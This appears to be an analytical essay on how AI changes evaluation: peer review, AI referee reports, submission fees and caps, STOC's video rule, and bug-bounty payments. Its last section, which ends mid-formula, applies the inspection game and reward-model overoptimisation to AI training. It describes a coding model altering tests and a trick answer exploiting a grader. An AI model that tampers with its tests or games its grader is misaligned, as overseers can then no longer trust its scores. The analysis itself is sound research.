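
Making research easier to produce can make refereeing less productive even if the number of papers stays the same. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models researchers who know how good their work is and an editor who sees only its scope. Broader papers are harder to produce and can contribute more. The editor decides how deeply referees examine papers of each scope, and researchers value deep examination because it turns their claims into established knowledge.

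Scope works here as a costly signal. In an invented example, a strong researcher would gain 6 from the deeper review the editor gives broad papers, and a weak one would gain 3. Producing the additional scope takes effort worth 4, so only the strong researcher does it. If AI cuts that effort to 1, both do. If the gains stay the same, the editor must then ask for three times as much additional scope to separate them again.

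In Spence's example, an employer could raise the bar without doing more work, but a journal can't, because its referees have to check the additional material. Achim proves that keeping a fixed difference between what strong and weak papers gain from review eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite supply can provide. The editor does better to narrow the difference by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce therefore reduces the knowledge that a given amount of reviewer time can establish, or at best leaves it unchanged.

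Referees in the model respond by volunteering less. They give time until the burden of another hour equals *φ* · *V*/*T*, where *V* is the knowledge that review establishes, *T* is the total time they give, and *φ* is how much they care about contributing. Suppose *V* grows with the square root of *T*, and the burden of another hour grows in proportion to the hours referees already give. If cheaper production reduces by 10% the knowledge that a given amount of reviewer time establishes, referees give about 7% less time and *V* falls by 13%.

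The available figures don't show that referees are giving less time overall. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But invitations more than doubled over the same period, so total acceptances did not fall. Editors had to ask about twice as many people for each acceptance, which makes more work for them. The lower acceptance rate may reflect too many requests more than a loss of interest in reviewing.

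Better verification works in the opposite direction. Achim shows that if referees need less time to examine a paper to a given depth, verified knowledge and reviewer time both rise, or at least don't fall. Automatic checks of code, calculations or formal proofs could have this effect, as could reliable information about quality before review begins. If the editor could observe quality directly, cheaper production would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time.

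Achim finds these improvements by comparing better and worse verification while holding the cost of producing research fixed, so the result doesn't show how fast verification must improve to keep up with cheaper writing. The improvements also require advance information that authors can't manipulate, which rules out an AI score they can raise by running the same tool beforehand. Achim also cites work by Liu and Tan on how more precise review can interrupt the loop between load and accuracy, which fits Bergstrom and Gross's finding that accurate review discourages weak submissions.

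### More reports and less reading

AI can make referees easier to find but reduce the number who read the paper. In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, a potential referee can decline the invitation, accept and write a report after reading the paper, or accept and submit an AI report without reading the paper. In the main calibration, accepting lowers the referee's payoff by 0.08, and a convincing report raises it by 0.25. An AI report submitted without reading brings only part of that reward, depending on how convincing it looks. If it brings at least 32% of the reward, or 0.08, submitting it is no worse for the referee than declining.

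When AI reports are less convincing than that, one potential referee in eight accepts, and all who accept read the paper. Once AI reports reach that point, everyone accepts, but still only one in eight reads the paper. An editor who wanted two reports used to invite about 16 people and got two real evaluations. Now two invitations produce two reports, but there is a 77% chance that neither referee has read the paper. As AI reports become still more convincing, even fewer referees read the paper, because reading it adds less to their reward.

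Detecting reports by referees who did not read the submission helps only partly. If the editor catches and discards half of them, the share of remaining reports by referees who did read it rises from 12.5% to 22%, and the editor loses 44% of all reports. The paper recommends combining detection with a higher acceptance rate. It argues that authors put less effort into polish when few referees read closely, so detection revives wasteful competition over polish and the editor has to compensate authors for it. But the model holds the number of authors fixed. If a higher acceptance rate attracted more submissions, as it does in the journal model described earlier, it would add to the reviewing load.

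These numbers come from a calibrated model, not from observed referees. The model also treats an unread AI report as pure noise. That is too pessimistic for a good AI reviewer, but it may be accurate for a referee who pastes a paper into a chatbot and forwards the result.

The experience of *Organization Science* supports part of the concern. The journal's essay *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that its AI-written reviews are narrower and harder to read than the others, and that editors rely instead on human-written reviews and their own judgement. Authors receive fewer good reports, and editors spend more time on each paper. The essay doesn't say how much more, but it describes work moving from referees to editors.

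Used differently, AI can improve what referees write. In 2025, ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on their submitted reviews. Reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews, which became clearer and more informative, and authors and reviewers engaged with each other more, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). The feedback improved reviews by asking reviewers to do a little more work, so it doesn't reduce their load.

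### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 shows how good an official AI review can be. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes the conference's system, which reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review. It examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and could search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its own draft.

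Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The gap was largest for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents thought the AI made more technical errors of its own and gave too much weight to minor issues. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

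Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 56% said it had not. About 47% thought it had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, while 49% thought it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. These answers support using AI and human reviewers together, but give little support for replacing the human reviewers.

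The pilot didn't try to replace human reviewers. Each paper still had at least two human reviews in the first phase, and the AI gave no scores or recommendations. The AI review was one more document to read, and some respondents found it too long. The conference coped with its growth mainly by recruiting. Submissions rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000, while the committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 people. This recruitment, rather than AI, is why there were fewer submissions per committee member than the year before.

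Experience with the AI reviews can't have caused that doubling, because authors submitted before seeing any. The published evaluation covers a single round of submissions, so it doesn't measure how authors responded the following year. It also has no comparison group within the conference, because every paper received an AI review.

### Replacing a referee with a shared AI report

*Fighting Fire with Fire*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, proposes a workflow that would save human time. Each submission would first get an AI review designed for the journal. Its authors would then either withdraw it or write a response, without changing the manuscript. Referees would receive the paper, the AI review and the response, and could spend less time on routine checks, though people would still make every decision.

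The main danger is that referees who read the same AI report make the same mistakes, as Gans found in his model. *Fighting Fire with Fire* measures this by treating each referee's report as a mixture of their own judgement and the AI's. If referees give the AI a weight *w*, the error in their average score has a variance of

*w*² · *A* + (1 − *w*)² · *B*

Here *A* is the variance of the AI's error and *B* is the variance that the referees' average would have without the AI. Adding referees or giving them more time reduces *B*, but the part that comes from *A* shrinks only if the AI gets better or the referees rely on it less.

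In one of the paper's examples, a journal replaces three referees with two who share the same total time and see an AI report. The AI is a worse judge than any of the three, with an error variance of 2 compared with 1.43 for each referee. The two referees give the AI report a weight of 20%, and the variance of the average score still falls slightly, from 0.476 to 0.463.

That result depends heavily on the weight given to the AI. By my calculation from the same formula, two referees and the AI do better than three referees alone only if that weight is between about 15% and 31%. At 50%, the variance rises to 0.65. The improvement also comes from adding the AI report, not from using fewer referees. If the journal kept all three referees, with the same total time and the same 20% weight on the AI, the variance would fall to 0.385. Dropping a referee means recruiting one fewer person, but it gives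 up much of the possible gain in accuracy.

In another of the paper's examples, total referee time falls by 10% and accuracy still improves. This example assumes that the AI is better and that the AI report and the authors' response make each hour of a referee's time about 28% more productive. A 10% saving would let a journal handle 11% more papers with the same referee time. *Management Science* received 22% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024, so the saving would cover about half of one year's growth.

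The workflow is only a proposal, so there is no data on how it would affect the number of submissions. Its model treats that number as fixed and leaves out authors who withdraw after seeing the AI review. It also leaves out the time authors spend on their response, which makes submitting more work and might discourage some weak papers. But authors who value quick feedback might submit earlier drafts to get it. The proposal calls for experiments before journals settle on a design.

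### Cheaper judging on its own

None of these models and deployments shows what applicants do when judging gets easier but applying doesn't. The models assume how applicants will respond, and the deployments measure hours, opinions or the quality of reviews. Most of the deployments also took place while AI was making submissions easier to write, so even a careful count of later submissions would mix the effects of easier judging and easier writing.

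The closest evidence comes from the hiring experiments that changed only who would evaluate an application. People told that AI would judge them usually applied slightly less, but they applied much less in the Stanford experiment, where AI would match them with employers. However, the applicants were reacting to an announcement and had not seen an employer answer faster, interview more people or make different decisions, changes that could bring in more applications over time.

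Even if applicants don't change their behaviour, evaluators can use up the time AI saves them by screening more candidates. Zapier used AI interviews to screen five times as many candidates per job. At that volume, a recruiter spends more time screening than before if AI cuts the time per candidate by less than 80%.

A conference could test how authors respond to AI review by introducing it in a random selection of subject areas, announcing this before the deadline, and comparing submissions across areas over the next few years. Authors in every area would have the same writing tools, so a difference between the areas would come from the change in reviewing. Counting papers per author would show whether the same people were submitting more, and following rejected papers to other conferences would show whether the work had only moved elsewhere.

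## Fees, quotas and other ways to restore a cost

When AI lowers the cost of applying, evaluators can restore some of it. In the journal model above, an author submits if the value of publication times the chance of getting it, *v* · *a*, is greater than the application cost *c*. An evaluator can raise *c* with a fee or a compulsory task, or lower *v* by giving successful applicants less. It can also cap the number of submissions per person. A cap takes no money, but it still raises *c* because an author who uses a slot for one paper loses the chance to use it for another.

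### Fees and refunds

On 1 September 2026, the *California Management Review* began charging authors to submit, after a sharp increase in manuscripts. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports that the journal already had submission caps and had found them insufficient.

A flat submission fee deters weak papers more than strong ones, because weak papers are less likely to be accepted. Suppose publication is worth $1,000 to an author, and the journal accepts 40% of strong papers and 5% of weak ones. Submitting a strong paper is then worth $400 on average, and submitting a weak one is worth $50. With a fee of $51, an author loses $1 on average by submitting a weak paper but still gains $349 by submitting a strong one. Mu notes that if the quality of papers is fixed and authors know it, a fee can keep out every weak paper without losing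 any strong ones.

Refunding the fee on acceptance puts more of the burden on weak papers. The fee then has to be about $53 instead of $51, because someone submitting a weak paper would get it back 5% of the time. Someone submitting a strong paper would get it back 40% of the time, and so would pay an average of $32.

But authors often don't know their chances. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, while the conference accepted about 25% of papers. Someone who wrongly gives a weak paper a 70% chance will still pay $51. And as in the journal model, a higher cost can lower the quality of what a journal publishes if reviewers judge papers better than authors do.

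Fees can also change how much work authors put into their papers, so Mu leaves submission fees out of the main model and charges for appeals instead. An author can pay to challenge a rejection, and the journal then evaluates the paper from scratch. With the numbers above, an appeal is worth $400 for a strong paper and $50 for a weak one, so a $100 charge would attract only strong papers. Mu finds that this can help the journal publish more good work. But it also adds to the reviewing, since 60% of the strong papers would need a second evaluation.

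The main objection to fees is that the same sum is a bigger sacrifice for a poor author. A refund doesn't remove this problem, because the author still has to pay first and risk losing the money. Authors whose universities cover the fee pay nothing, and Mu cites a proposal to forbid universities from paying. Another proposal combines a moderate fee with a delay. Wealthy authors can easily afford a fee and tenured authors can easily wait, so the combination gives neither group as large an advantage as a fee or a delay alone would.

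A fee that works for one journal may not help reviewers overall, because authors it deters may submit their paper to another journal, where it needs just as much reviewing. Lawford cites a result from *The Price of Submission* that fees reduce the total demand for reviewers only if some authors try fewer journals before giving up.

### How a cap makes authors choose

A cap on submissions can improve them even if the evaluator knows nothing about their quality. In Lawford's model, an author has *M* papers and may submit only *K* of them. The author submits the best *K*, which requires knowing only how the papers compare with each other. Overconfidence makes no difference if it leaves the order unchanged. Some evidence suggests that authors can rank their own work well. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than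 reviewers' scores did.

If the quality of papers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of those submitted is

1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1))

If paper quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and authors submit their best work, a cap of two papers per author gives submissions an average quality of 0.75 for an author with five papers, 0.86 for one with ten and 0.93 for one with twenty. AI tools that help people write more papers therefore improve what a capped journal receives, even if the papers are no better on average, because authors have more to choose from. Without a cap, the average would stay at 0.5 and reviewers would have more to read. But if authors can't tell which of their papers are best, the cap only reduces the number of submissions.

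A fee has an advantage over a cap because an author with five excellent papers can submit them all, while an author with none can submit nothing. The table applies Lawford's formulas to authors who have ten papers each, with the fee set so that reviewers receive an average of two papers per author. Half the authors are richer and half are poorer, and both groups write equally good papers.

| Rule | Papers per richer author | Papers per poorer author | Average quality of papers reviewed |
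|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Fee, equally heavy for everyone | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Fee, twice as heavy for poorer authors | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cap of two | 2 | 2 | 0.86 |

In the third row, the fee keeps out all the poorer authors, including those with excellent papers, and richer authors fill the space with their third- and fourth-best papers. The cap does better than the fee even when authors differ much less than this. In this example, the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee only has to exceed about 15% of the average. A fee does better if the authors who mind it least also tend to have the best papers.

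In the model, poorer authors are completely excluded only because no paper can be worth more than 1. Without that limit, they would still submit an occasional outstanding paper. The model also leaves out how authors might change their research plans in response to a cap on submissions, for instance by combining two small papers into one.

### Caps that hardly bind

Many evaluators now use caps, but some caps are much stricter than others.

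| Evaluator | Limit |
|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) | 3 submissions per author a year from January 2027, with at most 2 rejections without review |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions per author in any 24 months |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 6 applications per lead investigator a year |
| arXiv | 2 submissions a month per submitter |
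| STOC 2027 | 5 papers per author |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author |
| CVPR 2027, a computer vision conference | 25 papers per author |

The NIH introduced its limit of six applications a year in September 2025, after one investigator submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few investigators had been submitting more than six a year, so the rule stops extreme cases without much reducing the total. The same is true of the largest AI conferences. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) cites ICLR's count that, in the cycle before the limit, under 0.2% of authors had gone over 20 papers.

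Some conferences also limit newcomers. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* allow each author at most one paper with no author who qualifies as a reviewer, and qualifying requires an earlier paper at a recognised venue. ICLR has a similar rule for authors who have never published at a major venue. The aim is to ensure that submissions come with reviewers. These rules have the opposite effect to Qian and Yu's two-track hiring rule, which gives people without credentials an additional way in.

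Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such limits with a model they fitted to the NeurIPS experiments in which two panels judged the same papers. They added two stricter rules of their own.

| Rule | Papers kept out | Reviewing hours saved | Top 3% of papers accepted | Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 91% | – |
| ICLR's newcomer rule | 4% | 4% | 89% | 76% |
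| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The newcomer rules mainly affect the newest authors, who make up about 29% of authors in the model and are as able as everyone else. A past acceptance is a poor guide to ability because the reviews that produced it were noisy. In the simulation, authors with a past acceptance were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest.

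The cap of two is fairer to newcomers and saves much more work. The papers that authors hold back are worse on average than the ones they submit, as Lawford's model predicts, but they include about 6% of the papers in the top 3%. The accepted papers don't improve, because the conference would have rejected most of the weak papers anyway and now fills the places of the missing good ones with weaker work. Reviewers therefore gain more from a strict cap than readers do. The result assumes that authors judge their own papers much more accurately than a reviewer does.

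### Dropping a name from the paper

A cap on submissions per author is easy to evade because most papers have several authors. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, suspects that a team would remove the name of a supporting author who has reached the limit and submit the paper anyway. Zhong has no direct evidence but cites the number of papers per author at ICLR 2025.

| Position on the paper | Most papers by one author | Papers by the 100th most prolific author |
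|---|---|---|
| First author | 7 | 3 |
| Last author | 34 | 8 |
| Any position | 42 | 14 |

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last often heads the research group. Hardly anyone led more than a few papers, so a cap of 20 papers per author mostly affects people who supervised or helped. If they remove their names, the conference receives the same papers with less accurate author lists.

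A cap could count each paper only against its first author, but a limit of five would then affect very few people. arXiv's limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting. Counting each paper in full against every co-author's limit prevents this but discourages collaboration. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal whose submissions tripled in a year, introduced an annual quota in July 2026 with a formula that accounts for co-authorship.

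A cap on submissions per author doesn't limit the number of authors, even if no one evades it. Naito (2026) shows in *Flow-by-Flow* that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps a system within its capacity for only another 2.6 years. Slowing the growth is more useful in the long run, and halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before the load exceeds capacity. Naito counts limits per submitter among the measures that slow growth, but if everyone already submits the maximum, the load grows as fast as the number of authors.

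### STOC's five-paper limit and compulsory video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers in its 2027 call for papers. It also ended anonymous submission, required submissions to be public, and required a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work.

The organisers worried about the loss of self-screening. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that researchers in the field usually hold back papers that fall short of the conference's high bar. People who use AI to solve a problem in an unfamiliar field don't know its standards, so they can't be expected to do the same. They may also be unable to answer questions about the paper at the conference.

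STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, and that there might be many more without the new rules. Just after the deadline, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either previous year.

The rules may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66%, and ICLR's had tripled to 60,000. STOC's grew faster than SODA's and ITCS's, but its deadline was later, and AI tools may have improved in the meantime. The list also dates from before the video deadline. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the number under review may be lower. If a tenth of the papers had no video, about 1,500 would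 remain.

A limit of five papers does little to stop a newcomer from submitting one AI-generated paper. Publishing a list of authors' names may not deter newcomers much either, because someone with no reputation in the field has less to lose. A weak paper embarrasses authors whose colleagues will read the list, but they already had reason to hold back weak work.

The video is better suited to the problem because an author who understands a proof can record an explanation in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn the material first. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to appear on screen and give the talk. A reviewer may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, which limits the extra work. Watching all 1,665 videos at an average of 25 minutes would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee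 members.

In the Computational Complexity blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow agrees that the video checks understanding and adds some friction. He thinks a convincing AI-generated video of an author would be too expensive for now, though that may change. He worries that judging papers by their videos would hurt people who aren't native speakers of English, and that the five-paper limit could hurt students whose adviser is on many papers. Authors used to be able to submit early results and extend them before publication. With public posting, others could build on those results first, so some authors may hold their work back.

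### Paying with work or time

Evaluators could also require applicants to help with the evaluation. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that, for each paper submitted to a conference, its authors name one of themselves as a reviewer. That person would rank sets of ten short paper summaries and write full reviews of some of the finalists. This would take about 3.4 hours per submission, compared with about six expert hours under today's system. Unlike a fee, this work produces something the evaluator needs, and the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers.

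In the simulation, this system accepts 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today. But the simulation assumes that people who must read papers because they submitted their own will judge as accurately as today's reviewers, and no experiment has measured whether they do. Authors whose papers don't reach the final stage also receive no written review.

People may read papers poorly if they do it only because they must. Zhong argues that compulsory reviewing leads to rushed and formulaic reports, and an author could now ask a chatbot to do the sorting. Zhong proposes a system of points that people earn by reviewing and can spend at several conferences. A normal review might earn one point and an emergency review two, and a reviewer could exchange five points for an exemption from a reviewing duty. This would reward extra work, but a conference would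 still have to check that the reviews deserved their points.

Another option is to let people exceed a cap if they wait. Naito suggests allowing extra submissions after a waiting period tied to the person's identity, so that nobody can avoid it by opening another account. In simulations with assumed values for growth and capacity, the whole design delays overload by a median of three years compared with only improving reviewers' capacity. In most of the simulations, this advantage disappears if the design's effect on the load fades within about six years. Waiting doesn't favour the rich as a fee does, but it is harder on junior researchers who need a publication before their contract ends.

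### A few signals of interest

Medical graduates in the United States apply through a central service for residencies, the posts in which they train as specialists. Sending a finished application to another programme takes little effort, and in competitive specialties people apply to dozens, so programmes can't tell who would come. In the 2020–21 season, applicants in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) could each signal special interest to up to five programmes.

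Applicants received an interview offer from 58% of the programmes they signalled and 14% of the others. Much of that gap could arise because people signal programmes where they already have good chances. A better comparison is with the programme each applicant would have signalled next, which offered an interview 23% of the time, so the signal itself may have added about 35 percentage points.

A signal is informative because each applicant has a fixed number of them, so sending one to a programme means not sending it to another. AI can't remove that trade-off. A signal conveys what a carefully tailored letter used to convey, and applicants can still apply wherever they like.

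The effect on application volume depends on how many signals each applicant gets. In a hypothetical specialty, 500 people apply to 100 programmes, and each programme can interview 40. With five signals each, a programme receives 25 signals on average and has at least 15 interviews left for other people, so applying without a signal is still worthwhile. With 30 signals each, a programme receives 150 signals on average and can fill every interview from that group, so people have little reason to apply without one.

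Applicants in orthopaedic surgery got 30 signals each, and the average number of applications per person fell. A large allowance therefore works much like a cap on applications, while with a small one, programmes mainly learn who is most interested. Rich and poor applicants also get the same number of signals. However, applicants need to know where they have a realistic chance, so a student with a well-connected adviser may use the signals better.

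### Offering less for success

From 2019, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws, spending over $100,000 on 87 confirmed ones. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, as AI-written reports of invented problems piled up. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026.

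The average payment was about $1,150, so a report with a 5% chance of being right had an expected payment of about $57, enough to justify spending a few minutes with a chatbot. Without payments, the only possible rewards for the same report are satisfaction and recognition.

But ending payments also takes far more from good researchers than from bad ones. Someone whose report has an 80% chance of being right loses $920 in expected payment. A $65 deposit, refunded for genuine flaws, would also have made the weak report unprofitable, and would have cost the good researcher only $13 on average. Ending payments is simpler, though, and works well if skilled people report flaws for other reasons and careless ones report them mainly for money.

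Research employers can similarly reduce the reward for writing many papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider any number of works from before July 2026 but at most three from then onwards, which the candidates choose. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand their papers, for instance with a blackboard talk.

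Some European hiring committees already ask each applicant to attach three papers, as Huiberts describes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*. She argues that candidates for these jobs care only about their best three papers, because a fourth wouldn't count. Every committee she served on used this practice, but only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. The German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a small number of publications.

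This rule weakens the incentive to write minor papers, so it could reduce submissions to every journal at once. Submissions to *Organization Science* had increased more from schools that reward publications in leading journals than from similar schools. Researchers would still have some incentive to write more, however. By Lawford's reasoning, if a candidate has ten papers of randomly varying quality, an eleventh has a 3 in 11 chance of being among the best three. The rule also doesn't cap established researchers' earlier work, which someone just starting out can't match.

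A committee that considers three papers also has to read them. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate for only one, and he isn't sure that someone read it every time.

Most of the effects in this table come from models, simulations or simple comparisons.

| Instrument | Volume | Quality | Fairness | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission fee | Falls at that journal, but papers may go elsewhere | Rises if authors judge their chances well | Hard on poorer authors, even with refunds | Fewer attempts at journals where success is unlikely |
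| Cap per author | Falls only if the cap is strict, and new authors can offset it | Authors send their best work, but some good papers are lost | Equal for rich and poor, but may hurt students of busy advisers | Authors send their other papers to venues without caps |
| Newcomer limit | Falls slightly | No better, and slightly worse in simulation | Falls mainly on new authors | Newcomers have a reason to add an established co-author |
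| Video and public names | Doubled at STOC despite the rules | The video tests understanding | May disadvantage people who speak English as a second language | Authors may prepare for the talk as well as the paper |
| Reviewing duty | Unknown, but reviewers grow with submissions | Better in simulation if authors read carefully | Similar work for every submission | Authors have a reason to write for quick comparisons of summaries |
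| Waiting period | Slows repeated submission | Depends on who is willing to wait | Hard on people with urgent career deadlines | Authors may choose a faster venue |
| Signals of interest | Falls when the allowance is large | Shows interest more than ability | No extra fee, but good advice helps | Applicants choose programmes more carefully |
| No payment for success | Weak reports lose their financial appeal | May also lose skilled people who need the money | Favours people who can afford to work unpaid | People may look for flaws in projects that still pay |
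| Three works counted in hiring | Less reason to write minor papers | Rewards a few strong papers | Leaves established researchers' earlier work uncapped | Candidates concentrate on their best three |

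## When the evaluated party is itself an AI system

An AI system in training cannot opt out of evaluation, unlike a job seeker, who can decide not to apply after hearing that an employer uses an AI screener. The developer gives the system tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If flattering answers score better than correct ones, for example, training makes the system more flattering. This happens whether or not the system has any notion of a grader.

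An AI system in training can't hold back work that is likely to fail, so self-screening has no counterpart there. Gaming does have a counterpart, because training favours anything that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the work. The developer decides how many attempts to grade, and can grade more when grading is cheaper. Developers also behave much like applicants, choosing how often to test a model, which version to enter and which results to publish.

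Many graders are now AI overseers, which check or grade the work of other AI systems. They make checking cheap, and game theorists have a simple model of how cheaper checking affects people who might break a rule.

### The inspection game

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models a citizen who may commit a crime and an inspector who may check. The citizen gains *g* by committing the crime, but also incurs a larger penalty *p* if the inspector checks. The inspector loses *e* by checking and gains *D* by catching a crime. Neither knows the other's choice in advance.

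If violations happen with probability *x*, a check gains the inspector *x* · *D* on average, so checking is worthwhile only when *x* is above *e*/*D*. If violations were more common than that, the inspector would always check, and nobody would commit one. But everybody would commit violations if they were rarer, because the inspector would never check. The only equilibrium is therefore *x* = *e*/*D*. By the same reasoning, the inspector checks with probability *g*/*p*, so violating brings no gain or loss on average.

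With *D* = 100, reducing the cost of a check from 10 to 1 therefore cuts the violation rate from 10% to 1%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a more general game in which a check catches a violation only with probability *λ*. The violation rate then becomes *e*/(*λD*) and the inspection rate *g*/(*λp*), as long as neither exceeds 100%. The table uses *g* = 20 and, except in the third row, *p* = 100.

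| Situation | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A check costs 10 | 10% | 20% |
| A check costs 1 | 1% | 20% |
| A check costs 1, and the penalty doubles | 1% | 10% |
| A check costs 1 but catches only half of violations | 2% | 40% |
| A check costs 1 but catches only 15% of violations | 100% | 100% |

Violations fall in the second row, although the inspector checks no more often than before, because cheaper checks make the inspector willing to look even when violations are rare, and the citizen knows this. Doubling the penalty doesn't reduce violations, because the inspector responds by checking half as often.

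The fall to 1% depends on accurate checks, real penalties and a violator who weighs the gain against the risk. In the last row, checks miss so many violations that violating is worthwhile even when the inspector always checks, because the average penalty is 15 and the gain is 20.

The game also assumes that the inspector checks only when it is worth the cost. An organisation can do better by committing to a fixed rate of checking. If checks are accurate and the penalty stays at its original level, any rate above 20% makes every violation unprofitable. AI can make it affordable to check everything, and the number of remaining violations then depends on how many the checks catch and what happens to violators.

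The same arithmetic applies to an AI system in training, even if the system doesn't weigh anything. Suppose a system that writes software sometimes alters the tests its program has to pass, which raises its score by 20 if the grader misses it and lowers it by 80 if the grader catches it. Training will make the habit more common if the grader catches it less than 20% of the time, and less common if the grader catches it more often. A grader that catches 90% of altered tests will therefore remove that habit, but a subtler trick that it catches 10% of the time will spread if it comes up during training.

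### Certain audits on Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) describes a field experiment on how people responded to certain inspection in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before construction began that auditors were certain to come. Olken's engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, checked local prices and interviewed workers about their wages. He measured missing spending as the difference between what a village reported spending and what the engineers estimated the road had cost.

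Making an audit certain cut missing spending on the roads from 27.7% to 19.2%. The fall of 8.5 percentage points just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Olken's other comparisons put the effect between 4.8 and 9.1 points. Villages that auditors visited only after construction did about as well as villages they also visited during construction, so officials seem to have responded to the threat of an audit rather than to corrections by the auditors.

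Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending in the audited villages down to about 6%. The inspection game would predict almost none if the audits had been accurate and the penalties heavy. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which don't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The threat worked better on village heads who faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Penalties matter here, unlike in the table above, because the auditors came regardless of how honest they expected the village to be.

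Each audit cost about $500, and J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* puts the net benefit to a village at $245. A cheaper audit of the same quality would have increased that net benefit, but it wouldn't have recovered any of the remaining 19%, because auditors were already visiting every village.

Officials also changed who they hired. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households surveyed had someone working on the project. The auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who was hired.

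Olken considers the evidence that officials hired relatives out of nepotism suggestive but not conclusive. Relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs. Officials might instead have hired them because they trusted them to work hard under scrutiny, but people with many other social ties in the village should also be easier to trust, and the audits did not clearly get them more work. Even if it was nepotism, hiring a relative probably does less damage than stealing gravel, so the audits may still have been worthwhile.

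In another part of the experiment, hundreds of villagers were invited to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. As with the audits, the extra scrutiny mainly affected what people checked. In these villages, missing wages fell from 37% to 18% of reported wages, but missing spending on materials barely changed. Workers had a reason to ask about their own pay, while each villager would have gained only a little from checking the gravel. Materials made up most of the cost, so total missing spending hardly fell.

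### Optimising a model against its grader

An AI grader also misses some aspects of an answer, and training can lead a model to exploit those gaps. Developers can't have people judge every answer a model produces during training, so they often train a second model to predict people's judgements and use its scores. Such a grader can be very accurate on ordinary answers, but training a model to maximise its scores can still give poor results.

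In an invented example, a model produces several answers to a question and a grader picks the one with the highest score. The true quality of the answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 999 answers in 1,000, the grader's score equals the true quality. The other answer contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, although its true quality is 0.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the trick wins | Average score | Average true quality |
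|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set improves quality up to a point. Beyond that, the grader's score keeps rising while quality falls back to where it began. A developer who tested the grader on 100 random answers would probably find no mistakes. Cheaper grading makes it affordable to choose from more answers, so the grader has to be accurate on much rarer kinds of answer.

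Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and optimised another model against the smaller graders. The small graders' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the change in the large model's score followed the formula

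*d* · (*α* − *β* · *d*)

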